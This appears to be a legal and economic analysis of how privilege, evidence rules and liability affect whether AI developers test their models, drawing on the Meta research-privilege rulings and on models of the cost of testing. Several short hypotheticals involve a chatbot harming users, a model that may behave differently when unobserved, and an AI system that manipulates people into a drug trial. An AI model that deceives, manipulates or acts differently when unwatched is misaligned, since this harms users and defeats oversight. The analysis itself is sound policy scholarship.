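After hackers stole and published information about the Chinese dissident Guo Wengui, a client of the law firm Clark Hill, he sued the firm. Clark Hill said that its usual security contractor had investigated the breach for business purposes, while its lawyers had separately hired another company to help them prepare for litigation. In 2021 a federal judge found little support for this account. Clark Hill had shared the second company's report with its IT staff and the FBI, and had wanted the company's technical expertise more than legal advice.

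Later rulings went further. The convenience-store chain Rutter's hired an investigator before it knew whether a breach had happened, and a federal judge in Pennsylvania refused to protect the investigator's report, according to Greenberg Traurig. In *Leonard v. McMenamins* (2023), a judge in Washington State also ordered the release of emails between a company and its lawyers that they had copied to the investigator. The investigator's report in that case was the only meaningful analysis of the attack, so the plaintiffs would have had a substantial need for it even if it had been work product.

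A company can protect the records of an investigation done for its lawyers by keeping it separate, in practice, from its ordinary business investigation. In 2015 a federal judge in Minnesota let the retailer Target withhold most of the disputed records of a team that was advising its lawyers, because a different team had investigated the data breach for ordinary business reasons.

Frontier developers have a weak case for withholding records under these decisions. If a company's published framework promises a test, or SB 53 requires the company to summarise its results, the company would have run the test even without the threat of a lawsuit. The same is true of the root-cause analysis that the European code requires after a serious incident. A developer could have its lawyers commission a separate analysis, but the plaintiff would still get the required one.

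### Candid reviews get no special protection

Companies have asked judges for a broader privilege that would protect any candid review of their own mistakes, whether or not a lawyer was involved. They argue that employees will not write honestly if a plaintiff may read the result. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal judge in Washington, D.C., accepted a version of this argument and protected the minutes of meetings at which hospital staff discussed how to improve care.

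Most courts have since refused to extend this "self-critical analysis" privilege, and many reject it altogether. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured crew member wanted the minutes of his ship's safety committee. A federal appeals court held that the privilege, if it existed at all, did not cover routine safety reviews. The judges doubted that the risk of disclosure would stop many reviews, because companies have many other reasons to conduct them, including avoiding accidents and the lawsuits that follow.

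Courts also hesitate to create privileges because each one keeps relevant evidence from a jury, and a frank internal review may be the best evidence available. California's judges cannot create new privileges because the state's Evidence Code leaves that to the legislature. An appeals court rejected a privilege for internal reviews for that reason in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996). Legislatures have protected some reviews, such as those in which doctors assess each other's work.

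The reasoning in *Dowling* depends on a prediction about how companies behave. That prediction is fairly convincing for a shipping line, which has to inspect its ships regardless of evidence law, but less convincing for an AI developer deciding whether to run an expensive experiment that no law or customer requires.

### Patching a model after an injury

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if a company makes a product safer after an accident, a plaintiff may not use the improvement to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. Without the rule, a company might delay a repair for fear that jurors would treat it as an admission of fault.

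Suppose a chatbot persuades a user to stop taking epilepsy medication in March, and the developer adds a filter in April. In a federal trial over the March injury, the user's lawyer could not use the filter to prove that the earlier model was defective. The lawyer could use it for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or proving that a filter was feasible if the developer disputes this. Developers will therefore often concede that the fix was feasible and argue about whether a reasonable company would have made it sooner.

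The rule protects only changes made after the injury at issue in the lawsuit. If the April filter fails in July and a second user is injured, that user can use the filter at trial to show that the developer knew of the problem by April. Some harms develop over months of conversation, during which a developer may update its model several times. If the lawsuit is about a user's death, the rule does not cover changes made before the death, though the parties may dispute when the injury began.

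Rule 407 also covers only improvements, so federal appeals courts have generally let plaintiffs use a company's analysis of an accident even when they could not mention the repair that followed. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports GPT-4o's score in longer conversations and GPT-5's better performance. In a federal case, a plaintiff injured by GPT-4o before GPT-5's release could probably use GPT-4o's score, since it measures the old model. The judge might not let the plaintiff use GPT-5's better performance to prove that GPT-4o was defective. The rule limits only what the jury hears, so the plaintiff can still get the documents about the fix through discovery.

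California's version of the rule is narrower, which matters for the many suits against OpenAI in San Francisco's state court. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that the rule does not apply to strict liability claims. International Harvester had switched to a stronger metal for a gearbox after an accident, and the injured man could use the change to prove that the old gearbox was defective. The court thought a mass manufacturer was unlikely to leave a dangerous product unimproved just to keep evidence out of one trial, because it would risk many more lawsuits. By the same reasoning, Adam Raine's parents could offer the parental controls that OpenAI introduced after his death as evidence of a design defect, but not as evidence of negligence.

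### Four documents and Meta's lawyers

The most important recent dispute over withheld research concerns four documents in which Meta's researchers discussed advice from the company's lawyers. They date from November 2022 to July 2023, after young people and their families had begun suing over social media. The District of Columbia, which sued Meta in October 2023, received the documents in discovery and told Meta they might contain legal advice. Meta then claimed privilege and took them back.

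Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia read the documents in private and ruled for the District on 23 October 2025. Her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes them. In the first two, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of a study that showed Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. The third was about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health, and the fourth was about a presentation to executives on harmful content. According to Williams, the lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research, among other things.

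Williams rejected the District's argument that Meta had waived its privilege by publicly denying that it buried unwelcome research, because such a general denial does not reveal any particular legal advice. She relied instead on the crime-fraud exception, under which a client loses privilege over advice used to further a crime, a fraud or, in the District, other misconduct that undermines the legal process. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to "obfuscate its potential liability", but noted in a footnote that whether Meta had actually done so was not before her.

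Meta called the messages "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and denied that it had deleted or destroyed any findings (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, 2025). Meta asked Williams to reconsider, but she refused in January 2026, writing that it could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages (Curley, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*, 2026).

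A week later Magistrate Judge Peter Kang, a federal judge in California, reached the opposite conclusion about the same four documents. He was handling pre-trial disputes in the federal litigation against Meta and other companies. He agreed that lawyers who advise a client to destroy evidence can forfeit privilege, but found that nobody had destroyed any here. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) quotes his reasoning at length. The first two documents concerned the proposal for the Myst survey of teenagers and parents, which jurors in Los Angeles later heard about. Researchers had discussed changing its wording but had not done so, and Meta had already handed over seven versions of the study. The lawyers' edits to the presentation went ahead, but Meta had kept the earlier slides.

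Kang ordered Meta to produce the earlier versions it had kept but not disclosed. The plaintiffs could then compare the drafts and tell the jury what had changed, without reading the legal advice. Kang added that his ruling depended on those drafts existing. Three days later, the state court in Los Angeles also refused to apply the exception. It held that advice about the direction of research, or whether to publish it, stays privileged as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

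Two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, relied on both Californian rulings when they supported Meta's challenge to Williams's orders. Their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) argues that lawyers constantly warn employees against careless wording, such as calling a mistake "negligence" without legal training. Any such warning might make a lawsuit harder to win, so if that counted as obscuring liability, very little advice about legal risk would remain confidential. This is a strong objection to the breadth of Williams's reasoning, but a weaker defence of the advice she described if the lawyers did tell researchers to remove accurate findings from a study because investigators might read them.

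On 16 July 2026, the D.C. Court of Appeals denied Meta's petition for a writ of mandamus, an exceptional order that corrects a lower court before a case is over. The appeals court would have granted it only if the record had "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta used legal advice to further a fraud, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). Williams's orders therefore stood, and Meta had to hand over the documents. But the appeals court did not decide whether it would have ruled as she did, or whether Meta had committed a crime or fraud. Its decision also did not bind California courts.

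### Legal advice or business advice?

In August Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal trial judge in California, took a simpler approach that may matter more to AI developers, asking whether the lawyers had been giving legal advice at all. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports her view that a lawyer who comments on ongoing research is giving business advice, which is not protected. Where a message was legal advice, a researcher could still testify about the draft as it stood before the lawyer asked for changes.

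On 25 August, midway through the trial, she overruled Kang and gave the states the full text of a chat from July 2023. Its date and subject match those of the fourth document. Employees had been preparing slides for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. MLex (2026) reported from the courtroom that lawyers removed figures showing that teenagers saw eating-disorder content at 2.5 times the adult rate. They also changed a line saying that parents and teenagers were "worried" about social media to say that they "care deeply" about it. One employee guessed that the lawyers "don't want a paper trail" leading to executives who might have to testify.

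Mosseri told the court this was all news to him. Francesco Fogu, who had worked on the slides, testified that the instruction surprised him, but that the team could still give executives the figures orally and in linked reports. Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'* adds that he credited the presentation with prompting Instagram's special accounts for teenagers. So the chat is good evidence that lawyers tried to limit what executives saw in writing, but not that the executives never learned the figures.

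Keeping figures off an executive's slides could help a company defend against a claim for punitive damages, because the plaintiff usually has to prove what someone senior knew. But if the messages about removing the figures come out, jurors may conclude that the company was hiding a danger it understood. An AI developer would face the same problem if its lawyers cut a failure rate from a presentation to the committee that approves releases.

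No appeals court is likely to settle these disagreements soon. Meta agreed to its $17 billion settlement the day after the chat came out, and the settlement resolved the District of Columbia's claims, among others, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026). The private suits continue. At a later hearing, plaintiffs' lawyers complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege. The judge ordered Meta to re-examine its privilege claims over 300 documents, according to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*.

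Plaintiffs have also tried the crime-fraud exception in copyright suits against Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI over the books used to train their models. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected it in the Meta suit in 2025 after reading 50 documents in private (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Meta again averts loss of attorney-client privilege on Kadrey's asserted crime-fraud*, 2025).

### Lost records and tests that nobody ran

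A company must keep relevant evidence once it is involved in a lawsuit or should expect one. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) sets the penalties for losing electronic records covered by that duty. The rule applies only if the company lost the record by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it, and the plaintiff cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the plaintiff's case, the judge can order whatever is necessary to cure that harm, such as letting the plaintiff present evidence about the deletion. The harshest penalties require a finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of the information. The judge may then tell jurors to presume that the record was unfavourable to the company, or decide the case against it.

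These rules apply to both sides. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, was testifying for the states in the Oakland trial. Before the trial, Gonzalez Rogers warned that she might instruct jurors that they could draw an unfavourable inference from his deleted Signal messages, according to Daily Journal's *Whistleblower can testify at social media addiction trial despite deleted Signal messages* (2026).

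The duty to preserve evidence also permits much routine deletion. A developer that erases chat messages after 30 days usually faces no penalty under Rule 37(e) for messages deleted before it had reason to expect a lawsuit. Another law requiring the company to keep a record does not by itself change this, though the company may face a penalty under that law. OpenAI has dozens of suits pending over suicide and violence, so it can hardly claim not to expect more. It may have to preserve old versions of its models as well as documents, since an expert cannot test a version that no longer exists.

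Rule 37(e) does not apply to a test that nobody ran, because there is no record to lose. Parties must preserve evidence but do not have to create it. In a survey like Myst, if a lawyer persuades researchers to drop a question before the survey begins, there are no answers to destroy. The earlier draft would show that the company had considered the question, but not how teenagers would have answered it.

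Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher who studied virtual reality, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* that Meta's lawyers rejected entire studies because it would be "risky" for the company to know the results. Meta disputes that its lawyers could approve or reject research, and says it has approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. A company can approve many studies and still block the most worrying ones, so that number does not settle the dispute.

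Sattizahn also alleges that Meta erased data about the sexual grooming of children. Meta replied that privacy law requires it to delete information collected from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Sattizahn says the researchers had interviewed a mother, with her consent, and not the child. If Meta erased relevant data when it already expected a suit, Rule 37(e) could apply. If lawyers stopped a study before it started, a plaintiff would instead have to argue that a careful company would have carried it out.

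### How European courts treat missing evidence

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives claimants a stronger remedy when a company refuses to disclose evidence it has. Under Article 9, a court can order disclosure only of evidence at the company's disposal. It must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help with a huge file of test logs. If the company fails to comply, the court must presume under Article 10(2)(a) that the product was defective.

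| What happened to the record | American federal court | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| The company has it and disobeys an order to disclose it | The judge may treat disputed facts as proved | The court must presume a defect |
| The company deleted it when it expected a lawsuit | Penalties under Rule 37(e), the harshest only for intentional deprivation | Unclear, because the company no longer has the evidence |
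| The company deleted it earlier under a routine policy | Usually no penalty | Probably no presumption from the missing record alone |
| The company never ran the test | No penalty for lost evidence | No presumption for failure to disclose, but another may apply |

The European presumption does not require bad intent, so it would apply equally to a developer that withheld its test results to protect a commercial secret and one that wanted to hide a danger. The developer can rebut the presumption by proving that the model was not defective, though it would probably need the kind of evidence it had refused to disclose. The presumption covers only the defect, not the damage or its cause.

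Article 9 does not require a company to run new tests. According to the directive's preamble, a court can make a company create a document, but only by compiling or classifying evidence that already exists. A developer that never tested its chatbot's advice about epilepsy medication therefore has no test results to disclose.

Article 10(4) may still help the claimant. The court must presume a defect, or its causal link to the injury, if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. The preamble's examples of such complexity include machine learning and the difficulty of explaining how an AI system works internally. A user who stopped taking epilepsy medication could present the chat log, similar conversations reported by other users, and an expert's tests of the model. If this evidence made a defect likely, the developer would have to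 disprove it, and would have little evidence for doing so without tests of its own.

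## When testing pays and when ignorance pays

A developer has to decide whether to run a test before it knows what the test will find or whether anyone will sue. A company that cared only about money would compare its expected costs with and without the test. Those costs depend on the price of the test and any repairs, and on how courts will treat the written result.

### A test that costs $2 million

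Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that will cause $100 million of harm. A $2 million test will reveal the flaw if it exists, and the developer can then pay $30 million for a fix that prevents 80 percent of the harm.

Without the test, the expected harm is $10 million. Some victims will never sue and others will fail to prove their case, so assume that the developer pays for 60 percent of the harm on average, or $6 million.

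If the developer tests, it spends $2 million on the test and has a 10 percent chance of spending another $30 million on the fix, for an expected cost of $5 million. It may also have to pay for the $20 million of harm that the fix fails to prevent, and how much it pays depends on how courts treat the test report.

If the report proves that managers knew about the flaw, the developer's share of liability rises to 80 percent and punitive damages double the total, so $100 million of harm would lead to $200 million in damages. Testing then costs $8.2 million in all, and the developer saves $2.2 million by staying ignorant. If juries instead conclude from the report that the developer was careful, the developer might pay only 30 percent of ordinary damages. Testing then costs $5.6 million, which is less than staying ignorant would cost.

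| How courts respond | Cost of ignorance | Cost of testing and fixing | Cheaper for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record makes no difference (60 percent liability either way) | $6m | $6.2m | Ignorance, narrowly |
| The record raises liability to 80 percent and doubles damages | $6m | $8.2m | Ignorance |
| The record lowers liability to 30 percent | $6m | $5.6m | Testing |
| The record hurts as above, but courts also punish failure to test (90 percent) | $9m | $8.2m | Testing |
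| The developer always pays for all the harm | $10m | $7m | Testing |
| Society's total costs, for comparison | $10m | $7m | |

The test leaves society $3 million better off whatever the courts do. Damages don't count as a cost to society because they only move a loss from the victims to the developer.

In this example, not testing is slightly cheaper for the developer even when the record has no effect in court, because the developer pays the full cost of the test and fix but would have paid for only 60 percent of the harm they prevent. Testing becomes cheaper only if a good safety record brings the developer's liability below 50 percent.

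Punishing companies for what they knew also gives a developer a much stronger reason to fix a flaw it has found, even though it discourages the developer from looking for one. Under the harsh treatment in the second row, a developer that has found the flaw would expect to pay $160 million if it left the flaw alone and $62 million if it fixed it, a saving of $98 million. Without that penalty, fixing the flaw would save it only $18 million.

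These figures are invented, and the example is simplified. A real test can miss a flaw or raise a false alarm, and nobody knows in advance that the chance of a flaw is 10 percent. If it were below 4 percent, this test would cost society more than it saved. When a flaw has no fix, testing helps only if the developer will delay or cancel the release. The example also ignores legal fees, regulators and lost customers, and it assumes that the developer is indifferent to risk and can pay whatever a court awards.

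Two other assumptions make testing look worse than it may be. Assuming double damages is pessimistic for a company that has just spent $30 million on a fix, since Remington escaped punitive damages when it had only investigated its exploding shotguns. The example also assigns no value to the favourable record the developer has when the test finds nothing, which happens nine times out of ten.

### What economists predict

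Without the test, nobody would buy the fix, because it costs $30 million and would prevent only $8 million of expected harm. The test is valuable because it lets the developer spend the money only when the flaw exists. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) is the standard economic analysis of whether the law encourages companies to get such information. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises the results as showing that strict liability leads companies to learn as much about a danger as society would want, and to take the right amount of care. The reason, illustrated in the fifth row of the table, is that a developer that always pays for all the harm has the same costs as society.

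Shavell concluded that under negligence, the outcome depends on the details of the rule. In the example, if courts judged the developer's precautions only by what it knew, a developer that skipped the test would pay nothing, because no reasonable company would spend $30 million to prevent $8 million of expected harm. Testing would then cost at least $5 million more than not testing. If courts treated skipping the test as careless in itself, the untested developer would pay for the full $10 million of expected harm, and testing would be much cheaper.

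The incentive can even be too strong. Louis Kaplow and Shavell pointed out in another 1992 article, which Bajtelsmit and Thistle also discuss, that a company that takes due care avoids liability. If testing and fixing counted as due care, the developer would pay nothing for the remaining harm. It would then be willing to spend up to $7 million on a test worth only $5 million to society.

A duty to publish test results also changes a company's incentive to test. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled companies that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. When disclosure is voluntary, a company publishes only good results. Buyers are only somewhat suspicious of a company that publishes nothing, because it may never have run the test.

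When disclosure is compulsory, a company that tests its product must publish the result. Let π(h) be its profit when buyers expect the product to cause harm h. The company's gain from testing, before the cost of the test, is E[π(h)] − π(E[h]), which is its average profit when buyers know the true harm minus its profit when they assume the average harm. In the model, this gain is always positive because the company can adjust its price and sales to the result. But the gain is smaller than under voluntary disclosure, where the company can hide a bad result, so fewer companies test.

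Compulsory disclosure therefore makes better use of what companies know, but voluntary disclosure leads them to find out more. Polinsky and Shavell show that either can be better for society, even if companies are liable for negligence. Under strict liability the two policies are equivalent, because buyers who expect full compensation have no reason to care how dangerous the product is.

California's SB 53 is partly a disclosure duty of this kind. It makes large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments but lets each write its own safety framework, so a developer could reduce what it must disclose by promising fewer tests. The model fits AI imperfectly because the victims in it are the buyers, who can refuse a product that worries them. The victims of a cyberattack or an engineered pandemic may never have used the AI system that contributed to it, so a published warning would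 do less to protect them.

Polinsky and Shavell note that compulsory disclosure would not have this drawback if a government could perfectly control how much companies investigate. Actual testing rules are far less complete. American manufacturers must test bicycle brakes for a rider who weighs 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. They must expose mattresses to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test whether the smoke is toxic.

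### Ignorance makes causation harder to prove

Lawyers found a simpler advantage to ignorance in cases about toxic chemicals. The plaintiff usually has to prove both that a substance can cause the disease and that it caused the plaintiff's own illness. The first requires scientific studies, which the manufacturer is often in the best position to carry out. If nobody has done them, the claim is likely to fail, however dangerous the substance is.

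Two law professors developed this argument in 1997, and Ramakrishnan draws on both. Wendy Wagner, in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, criticised the rules on causation for giving manufacturers perverse incentives. Margaret Berger, in *Eliminating General Causation*, explained why a company might rationally decide that testing its products and publishing the results would do it more harm than good. Berger wanted to make companies liable for failing to develop and share important safety information, without requiring victims to prove that the product had made them ill.

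The argument applies to some AI harms much better than others. If a chatbot tells a user to take a dangerous combination of drugs, the chat log shows the connection, and the user or family will often have a copy. It is far harder to prove that months of conversation can make a healthy person delusional, as Allan Brooks alleges in his suit against OpenAI. Proving it may take a study of many users, and the developer has the data.

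Outsiders can investigate some AI dangers themselves, which limits what a developer gains by not testing for them. A plaintiff's expert can measure how often a public chatbot gives bad medical advice by quickly asking it thousands of questions. Nobody could measure the effects of 20 years of breathing asbestos that fast. But the expert cannot simulate how a chatbot affects a lonely teenager's mind, and cannot test a model that the developer uses only internally.

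### Would strict liability solve the problem?

Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of being sued gives companies another reason not to investigate dangers, in addition to existing ones such as the fear of bad publicity. A developer that investigates can cite its diligence in court, but it also produces evidence of causation and of what it knew. After one worrying result, the developer may prefer not to think hard about it, disclose it or investigate further.

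None of this is unique to AI, but Ramakrishnan thinks it does more damage there. Most of the expertise on frontier models is inside the companies that build them, and some of the worst possible dangers are still poorly understood. Federal agencies can also demand tests or recalls from car and chemical manufacturers, while AI developers have no comparable regulator. SB 53 and the European code weaken that last point somewhat.

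Ramakrishnan expects strict liability to help only a little. Plaintiffs would no longer need to prove carelessness, so a record of what managers knew would matter less. But evidence that managers knew of a danger would still support punitive damages and encourage juries to award more for pain and suffering. A legislature could abolish both kinds of damages, but compensation for the remaining losses might then be too small to make companies careful.

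Going by the example, this objection matters only if punitive damages are large. A developer that always paid compensation would spend $7 million with the test and $10 million without it. If the test report led to punitive damages, skipping the test would be cheaper only if compensation and punitive damages together exceeded two and a half times the harm.

The objection about causation is more serious. Suppose victims can prove that the model hurt them in only half of cases without a test report, but in every case with one. Even under strict liability, the developer would then pay $5 million if it didn't test and $7 million if it did. Shavell's favourable result for strict liability therefore depends on victims being able to prove what hurt them whether or not the developer has tested.

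Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to let anyone download its model. If criminals use a downloaded copy for a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to show which model was involved. If the criminals had to use the model on the developer's servers, the developer's logs could identify them. This gives the developer a reason to allow downloads, even though that is more dangerous. Under negligence, it also has to worry that a jury will find this choice careless, but under strict liability, its duty to compensate the victims doesn't depend on whether it was careless.

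Gabriel Weil favours strict liability for a different reason. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares building frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities for which people must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. After a road accident, he observes, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the journey was worth the risk. He expects a developer that performs all the standard tests to escape liability for negligence, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. It is doubtful that the developer would escape if its engineers knew this, because a jury could well find it careless to rely on safeguards they expected to fail.

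The argument is stronger for tests that are not yet standard. Developers who pay only when they fall short of best practice have a reason to run the usual tests and stop there, whereas having to pay for all the harm they cause gives them a reason to look for dangers those tests miss. Weil thinks that developers know better than regulators where to look, and that liability would slow them down only when the expected harm came close to the benefits.

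Ramakrishnan replies that developers do not collect all the benefits. If a developer had to pay whenever a user deliberately overdosed after asking about safe doses, it would probably make its chatbot refuse many harmless questions about medicines, because it earns little from the good most of its answers do.

Strict liability encourages a developer to test for a danger when victims could prove causation without the developer's help, as they often can with a chat log. It discourages testing when the developer's own research would supply proof that victims otherwise lack.

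### Making it expensive not to test

The table suggests another remedy, which is to raise the cost of ignorance. American courts already do this to some extent by holding manufacturers to what reasonable testing would have revealed, as in the Borel asbestos case. The developer in the example would have trouble defending its decision to skip the test, because $2 million would have bought a 10 percent chance of preventing $80 million of harm with a $30 million fix, an expected gain of $5 million before the cost of the test.

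A plaintiff may still struggle to win by arguing that the developer failed to test. Many American courts do not recognise failure to test as a separate claim, because a missing test does not injure anyone by itself, and treat it as part of a claim about careless design or inadequate warnings. The plaintiff has to show that the test would have exposed the fault and that the developer would have responded by fixing the model or holding it back. Weil has argued in more recent work that this requirement will often defeat negligence claims, since nobody can trace a harmful answer through a model's workings to a missing test.

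Ramakrishnan answers that judges often relax the rules on causation when those rules would shut out a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. In failure-to-warn cases, for example, courts often presume that the injured person would have heeded a proper warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital had told a patient to take twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she died of a rare lung disease. It was hard to prove that the excess, rather than the drug itself, had killed her. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a court can find that the negligence caused it.

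This reasoning would help the family of a user who died after following a chatbot's medical advice, if the developer had skipped a test for dangerous medical advice. It would help less if the complaint was that the developer should have spent another month on general red-teaming, because it is harder to say which accidents an extra month would have prevented. If the model still exists, the plaintiff may also be able to have an expert run the missing test and report what the developer would have found.

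The duty to test is weakest for the dangers that most need research. A jury can easily fault a developer for skipping an inexpensive test that its rivals run. It has much less basis for doing so when no established test exists, and Choi doubts that reasonable care requires cutting-edge methods.

Suppose a developer is considering a $2 million experiment to see whether its model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching. No other company has tried the experiment, and nobody can estimate the chance that it will find anything. If the developer skips it, a plaintiff will struggle to show that a reasonable company would have run it. If the developer runs it and finds a problem, it has created the first proof that the danger was discoverable. Courts might, for example, hold a company liable for 90 percent of the harm if it skipped a routine test, but for much less if it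 skipped original research. The extra damages that Ramakrishnan suggests for failing to investigate would increase what a company owes for skipping original research.

### Diligence, customers and reputation

Developers do test their models, and testing gives them some legal protection. It protects them more reliably against punitive damages than against compensation, which Remington still had to pay. If a test report helped an AI developer in the same way, the developer's liability would stay at 60 percent with no punitive damages, and testing would cost $6.2 million, compared with $6 million for ignorance. Even a small commercial benefit from testing would make up the difference.

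Diligence would help a developer more if the developer had to prove it was careful. Ramakrishnan proposes that a clear malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to commit suicide, should be enough to take a negligence claim to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A judge could go further and make the developer prove that it took reasonable care. A developer with no test records would then have little evidence to show the jury.

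The commercial benefit of testing could justify it even where the test report raises both liability and damages, as in the second row of the table. Suppose the flaw would also drive away customers, and the fix would prevent 80 percent of those losses too. Testing then becomes the cheaper choice once the flaw threatens more than $27.5 million of business. A serious fault in its main product could easily cost a company with billions of dollars in revenue that much.

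But this works mainly when the people who get hurt are customers. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market pressure supports liability fairly well for accidents that harm a product's users, but poorly for catastrophes that harm outsiders. A hospital will stop paying for a model that recommends the wrong doses. The risk that the same model might help a stranger make a biological weapon gives the hospital much less reason to switch, and the hospital would probably never find out if that happened.

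Competition can also make testing more expensive. If a test delays a release by a month, the lost sales may cost far more than the test itself, and a rival may release first. Trout describes the contest for market share among frontier developers as existential, which would give managers a reason to cut short even a cheap test. OpenAI allegedly squeezed its safety evaluation of GPT-4o into a week to beat Google, which would be an example if true.

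Ramakrishnan quotes a survey of the evidence which found that the reputational harm from a lawsuit often deters companies more than the money they have to pay. This doesn't necessarily favour testing, because an injury does more damage to a company's reputation if newspapers can quote an engineer who predicted it.

A developer that cares about its reputation probably has more reason to test for dangers that outsiders would find anyway. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, so OpenAI cannot expect a common fault to stay secret and would do better to find it first. A developer can more realistically hope that nobody will discover a rare fault, or one in an unreleased model.

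### When the developer cannot pay

These incentives all depend on the developer having enough money to pay for the harm. Suppose the developer in the example could afford only $40 million in damages. Even if courts held it liable every time, it would expect to pay no more than $4 million without the test. Testing and fixing cost $5 million before any damages, so skipping the test would cost less under every rule in the table.

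The problem is worse for catastrophes. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model has a 2 percent chance of causing $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three sets of safety measures.

| Safety measures | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to society | Expected loss to the developer if always liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4bn | $100m |
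| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2bn | $50m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1bn | $25m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $5m |

Society would want the comprehensive measures. Under strict liability, the developer would stop at the basic ones, because the advanced measures cost another $40 million and reduce its own expected loss by only $25 million. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the developer a better incentive, since a company that takes enough care may escape liability and survive.

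His figures support this for the advanced measures but not for the comprehensive ones. If the advanced measures protected the developer from all liability, they would cost it $50 million, compared with a total of $60 million for the basic measures and the risk that remained. But the comprehensive measures cost $200 million, and the developer expects to lose only $100 million if it takes no precautions, so even complete immunity would not make them worth buying. If courts required the comprehensive measures for immunity, the developer would do better to buy the basic ones and accept the risk of ruin.

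A company facing a ruinous lawsuit may also become more reckless. Ramakrishnan warns that between the accident and the judgment, it could be tempted to gamble on a risky new model that might earn enough to save it, since it has little left to lose if the model fails.

How many developers are in this position depends on the size of the disaster. Commercial insurers will cover at most roughly $20 billion for one company. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thought in 2025 that a judgment of that size could plausibly bankrupt most AI start-ups, though Anthropic might be able to raise the money from investors. Google and Microsoft would almost certainly be able to pay it. No developer could pay for a disaster that cost several trillion dollars.

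Weil proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages for near misses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The developer can afford to compensate them, but the incident suggests that the system might deceive people on a much larger scale. Weil would make the developer pay for the injuries and for the risk of a catastrophe whose damages no company could afford.

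The plan depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000, punitive damages could cover a disaster 1,000 times as large as the most a developer can insure. With Trout's limit of $20 billion, they could cover a $20 trillion disaster. With only 10 near misses per catastrophe, they could cover $200 billion, and Weil accepts that liability would then do little about the most extreme risks.

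American law would also have to change, or at least be read more loosely, because an award for a near miss might need to be hundreds of times the compensatory damages, far more than *State Farm v. Campbell* normally allows. Courts would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and Weil acknowledges that this will take better methods than now exist.

Weil ties these damages to the danger a developer created, so unlike ordinary punitive damages, they would not increase merely because a test report proved that managers knew of the danger. But the developer's own tests might be the best evidence of how close the near miss came to a catastrophe. A developer that had never measured the danger could argue that the court was guessing.

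Insurance can pay victims when a developer cannot, but it doesn't always encourage the developer to learn about its risks. Bajtelsmit and Thistle consider a company that does not know whether its activity is safe or dangerous. If it remains ignorant, it can buy insurance at a price that reflects the average danger. If it investigates, it may discover that its activity is dangerous, and so costs more to insure and to make safe. A company that dislikes risk may prefer the average price to that gamble, even though the information would help it choose better precautions. This probably matters more to a small start-up than to a company like Google, which can absorb the higher costs.

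An insurer could counteract this by charging less to developers that test thoroughly. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers will succeed, because they largely failed with cyberattacks. Cyber insurers mostly assess companies with long questionnaires that miss important technical details, and they base most premiums on a company's revenue or industry. A company that improved its security therefore saved little on its premium, and most of the benefit went to the insurer. The insurers also had poor evidence about which safeguards worked, partly because the lawyers they supplied to oversee investigations sometimes did not want that information written down.

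## What firms do when records carry legal risk

A company that has been hacked faces much the same problem as a developer that has found a dangerous flaw in its model. In both cases, staff need a written account of what went wrong, but anyone who later sues will ask for it. Thousands of companies have been hacked, so cybersecurity offers some evidence of what firms do when a candid record could hurt them in court.

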